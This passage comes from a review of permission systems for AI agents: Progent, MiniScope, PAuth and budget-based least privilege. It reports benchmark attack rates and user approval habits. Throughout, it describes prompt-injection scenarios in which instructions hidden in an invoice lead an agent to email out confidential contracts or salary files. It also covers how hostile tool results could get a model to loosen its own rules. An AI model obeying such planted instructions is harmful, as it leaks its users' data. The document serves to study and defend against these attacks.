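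Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that agents read. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which also wrote Progent's rules. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

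These results came from a setting that automatically approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. This is a tough test, but the low attack rate therefore depends more on the model's judgement in writing rules than on the solver's guarantee. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) had warned that hostile tool results could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The approval step addresses that risk only if someone sometimes refuses an expansion. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, attack success on AgentDojo fell to 0%.

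The AgentDojo test also allowed common read-only tools for every task, so it is good evidence that Progent can stop an agent from emailing out the salary spreadsheet but only weak evidence that it would stop the agent from opening it. To limit access from Ana's 40,000 files to 3, a company would also have to restrict reading, which would probably require more approvals than the test did.

A simpler approach is to remove whole tools. According to Parkinson and colleagues, the AgenTRIM system restricts the tools an agent sees at each step. Shi and colleagues tested a cruder filter, in which a model picks the tools once before the task starts. More attacks succeeded and fewer tasks were completed than with Progent. Ana's agent needs a tool for reading files, and a filter that ignores the tool's inputs has to allow it for every file or remove it. Choosing again at each step should help with timing,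 for example by withholding the mail tool until the agent has something to send, but the filter would still have to allow reading every file or none.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use the scopes that services already offer. MiniScope takes the agent's plan as a list of calls and calculates the cheapest set of scopes that permits all of them. If xᵥ is 1 when the agent receives scope v and 0 when it doesn't, and cᵥ is the cost of that scope, MiniScope minimises

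Σ cᵥxᵥ,

on condition that at least one chosen scope covers each call. The cost is the number of functions a scope permits. Suppose a mail service has a reading scope with 10 functions, a sending scope with 3 and a full-access scope with 25. An agent that has to read and send mail gets the first two, at a cost of 13, instead of the third.

This calculation is useful because services' scopes overlap in confusing ways. For 24 of Google Calendar's 37 functions, more than one scope permits the call. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes, the commercial models matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time and the open ones 20–34%. The measure MiniScope uses to compare scopes is crude, however, because it counts sending a message the same as listing folders. Sometimes two scopes each permit a call and neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*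 (2026) points out that MiniScope leaves such choices to this measure and doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

MiniScope keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and asks the user before it grants a new scope, which the user can allow once, for the session or always. In the invoice attack, Ana's agent would start with permission to read files and would need her approval to send mail. If she had chosen "always" for sending mail a week earlier, she would see no prompt. *CreepScope* (2026) argues that checking each call does not ensure least privilege over an agent's lifetime, because every call can be permitted while the agent keeps permissions it no longer needs.

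The scope for reading files would still cover all 40,000. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't stop an agent from misusing a scope it already has, and they don't measure attack success. They tested it with requests generated by a language model for ten real applications, including Outlook, Gmail and Google Drive. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. Having a model choose the scopes instead cost about $0.063 more per request for tasks that spanned several applications.

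They also applied the calculation to connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025 and found six with more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 functions, but its advertised actions needed only 32. The extra functions included changing and deleting mail, although the connector only offered to read it. The suppliers may have changed these connectors since. The method is a practical way to check a product before approving it, and it needs only public documentation.

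### PAuth: permission for the exact request

An OAuth scope can allow transfers but can't express "transfer $100 to Bob". Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose a system called PAuth in which the user's request itself defines what the agent may do:

1. The user approves the text of the task, and the software signs it so that the agent can't change it.
2. Each service has its own language model translate the text into a short program in a restricted language.
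3. Ordinary code works out from this program which calls the service should expect, including their inputs and any conditions.
4. Services sign the values they return.
5. When a call arrives, the service recalculates the expected inputs from the signed values and compares them with the actual ones.

In one example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance if it exceeds $1,000. The card company returns a signed balance of $1,200, so the bank accepts a $300 payment to the card. If the agent tries to pay $301 or pay somebody else, the bank asks the user first.

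PAuth could limit Ana's access to three files if she named all three. If she only wrote "Check Harland's October invoice", the outcome would depend on where the order number came from. If the accounting system returned it as a separate field, the file store could verify it. If a model had to find it in a scanned letter, the file store couldn't predict the right value and would prompt Ana.

Sharma and colleagues adapted AgentDojo and added shopping tasks, for a total of 100. They also created 634 improper calls by changing amounts or recipients, using the wrong tools or skipping conditions. PAuth stopped all 634. Of the 100 tasks, 71 ran without an extra prompt as originally worded, and all 100 did after the researchers rewrote the vague ones. The main translations used GPT-4.1, and three other models produced correct results on the subsets tested. Translation cost an average of $0.002 to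 $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each service has to pay for it.

The rewriting does part of the agent's job. One original task asks the agent to check and update a rent payment, and the rewritten version gives the new amount. An agent can fill in such details itself and show the user the new text, but then the user has to notice if a malicious document supplied the amount. Every service also receives the text of the task. If Harland's system took part, Harland could learn from Ana's request that she suspected it of overcharging.

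| | Progent | MiniScope | PAuth | Labels plus instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the limit comes from | Rules that a model writes from the request | A calculation from the agent's plan | Each service's translation of the request | No enforced limit |
| Finest limit | A tool with particular inputs | An existing scope | One exact call | None |
| Attacks | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% | Not measured | Stopped 634 of 634 improper calls | Not measured |
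| Tasks | About as many completed as before | Not measured | 71 of 100 without extra prompts, or 100 of 100 after rewriting | Up to 51.1% completed without a powerful tool |
| Added cost | Model calls to write and update rules | 1–6% more time | $0.002–$0.038 per task at each service | A few more words for the model to read |

The attack figures don't show that PAuth is safer than Progent, because the tests used different attacks. Progent was tested against instructions meant to mislead the agent, which could also mislead the model writing its rules. The PAuth tests used altered calls and didn't include attempts to manipulate the translation, such as getting a user to paste hostile text into a request.

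### Prompts that people stop reading

All three enforcement systems fall back on asking a person. MiniScope would do this often. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the user was. Someone who gave an agent 20 requests a day would see roughly 4 to 12 prompts. Only 6% of Progent's rule updates needed approval, but that figure was probably lower because the test allowed all read-only tools.

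*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were presumably for legitimate work, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. It would be more useful to know what share of harmful requests people approve. If 1 prompt in 500 is harmful, a user who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time and learns that reading the prompts is a waste of effort.

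A prompt's usefulness also depends on the information it gives the user. "Allow this agent to read your files?" doesn't help Ana detect an attack, but "Allow it to open Salaries 2026 while checking Harland's invoice?" probably would. PAuth and Progent can produce prompts this specific because their limits include the inputs to each call. MiniScope would need finer scopes to do so, and Zhu and colleagues chose coarse ones partly to avoid tiring the user.

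Fewer approval prompts mean broader permissions or more false denials. An administrator can set Progent to refuse every expansion of permissions, which gave the best security of its fully automatic settings. But Ana's agent then couldn't get the order and contract it learned about from the invoice unless the initial rules already covered them.

### Permitted actions that do harm together

Ana's agent may need to read a supplier's invoice, open a confidential contract and send an email. Each action is reasonable for some task, but an agent that can do all three could follow malicious instructions hidden in the invoice and email the contract to an outsider. A system that checks each action separately can miss this.

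*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a ban on certain combinations. An agent starts with few permissions and borrows others for a limited time, paying from a budget that refills gradually. Every borrowed permission has a weight w, such as 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price per minute is

s × Σw, with s = 1/(1 − φ),

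where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent has already assembled. The main forbidden combination is untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. Reading Harland's invoice gives Ana's agent one of the three, so s is 1.5. Opening the contract makes it 3. Sending mail would complete the combination, and the system refuses it at any price. The agent can't get round this by giving up access to the contract, because it may still remember what it read.

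This rule would stop the invoice attack even if the attack completely misled the model. It would also stop Ana's agent from telling Harland that the price doesn't match the contract. She may well want the agent to send that email, and she would need an exception to allow it, so the proposal would reduce the number of prompts but not eliminate them.

The proposal includes a simulation but no experiment. In the simulation, an agent under attack gained access to eight private code repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before its budget ran out, and couldn't publish any of them. This result follows from parameters chosen to illustrate the idea. The October test of labels covers only one part of the proposal, whether agents respond to visible costs.

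In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan suggests a similar ban for companies, a maximum set of permissions for each role, and a classifier that narrows those permissions for each task. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* describes a way to check for dangerous combinations across several agents before they run, which could catch the pair described earlier that can together send out salary data.

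Repeating a single permitted action can also do harm. An agent that may pay any invoice under $500 could pay a hundred of them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey from September 2026, calls limits on such totals "aggregation bounds" and lists them, along with enforcement at the moment of each call, as the main unresolved gaps. *Access Control for Agentic AI* gives the example of two agents that are each allowed one purchase and so make two between them. To prevent this, the agents need a shared count that they can't both read before either has updated it.

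### Limits on effects, and what the tests leave out

Most of these systems restrict tools or calls. *Access Control for Agentic AI*, published in November 2026, argues for restricting effects instead: which data an agent reads, who receives it, what changes and how much money the agent spends. For the invoice task, Ana's company might let the agent read the three documents but bar it from disclosing anything to anyone outside the finance department. That limit would cover disclosing the contract by email, sharing link or calendar invitation, whereas blocking the mail tool would stop only the email.

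It is difficult to know what each tool does. Somebody has to describe its effects accurately and check the description again when the supplier changes the tool. The description could easily miss an effect. For example, a tool described as sharing a Copilot notebook would also give access to the files inside it.

The best limit also depends on how the agent plans to do the work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey from the same month, describes an assistant that can prepare a report locally or send the records to an outside service. If the assistant plans to use the outside service, a system could grant only the permissions that plan needs and still disclose records unnecessarily. MiniScope has this weakness because it minimises the scopes for whatever plan the agent submits.

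Zhou and Zhang also want evaluations to count the unauthorized effects an agent could still cause, as well as what it did. A test of behaviour alone would give Ana's agent full marks for opening the right three files, even though it could have opened 40,000. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* suggests measuring how much extra authority an agent holds and for how long, which neither attack success nor task completion captures. In a simple version for files, an agent able to open 57 unneeded files for ten minutes would score 570 file-minutes, against 399,970 for Ana's unrestricted agent over the same period.

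None of the tests of Progent, MiniScope, PAuth and privilege labels used employees' own requests in a deployed office suite. MiniScope came closest by using the real permission structures of Outlook and Gmail, but a model wrote the requests. AgentDojo's office tasks use a simulated mailbox, calendar and file store. *Access Control for Agentic AI* compared 55 recent systems and found that none covered all five parts of its model (grants, plans, delegation, data flow and changing state). It doesn't measure the model's performance in operation.

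Real companies have old folders, badly named files and contracts with forgotten amendments. These tests therefore give little idea of how often a system would leave out a document that Ana needed, or how long she would put up with its questions before asking to have the limit turned off.
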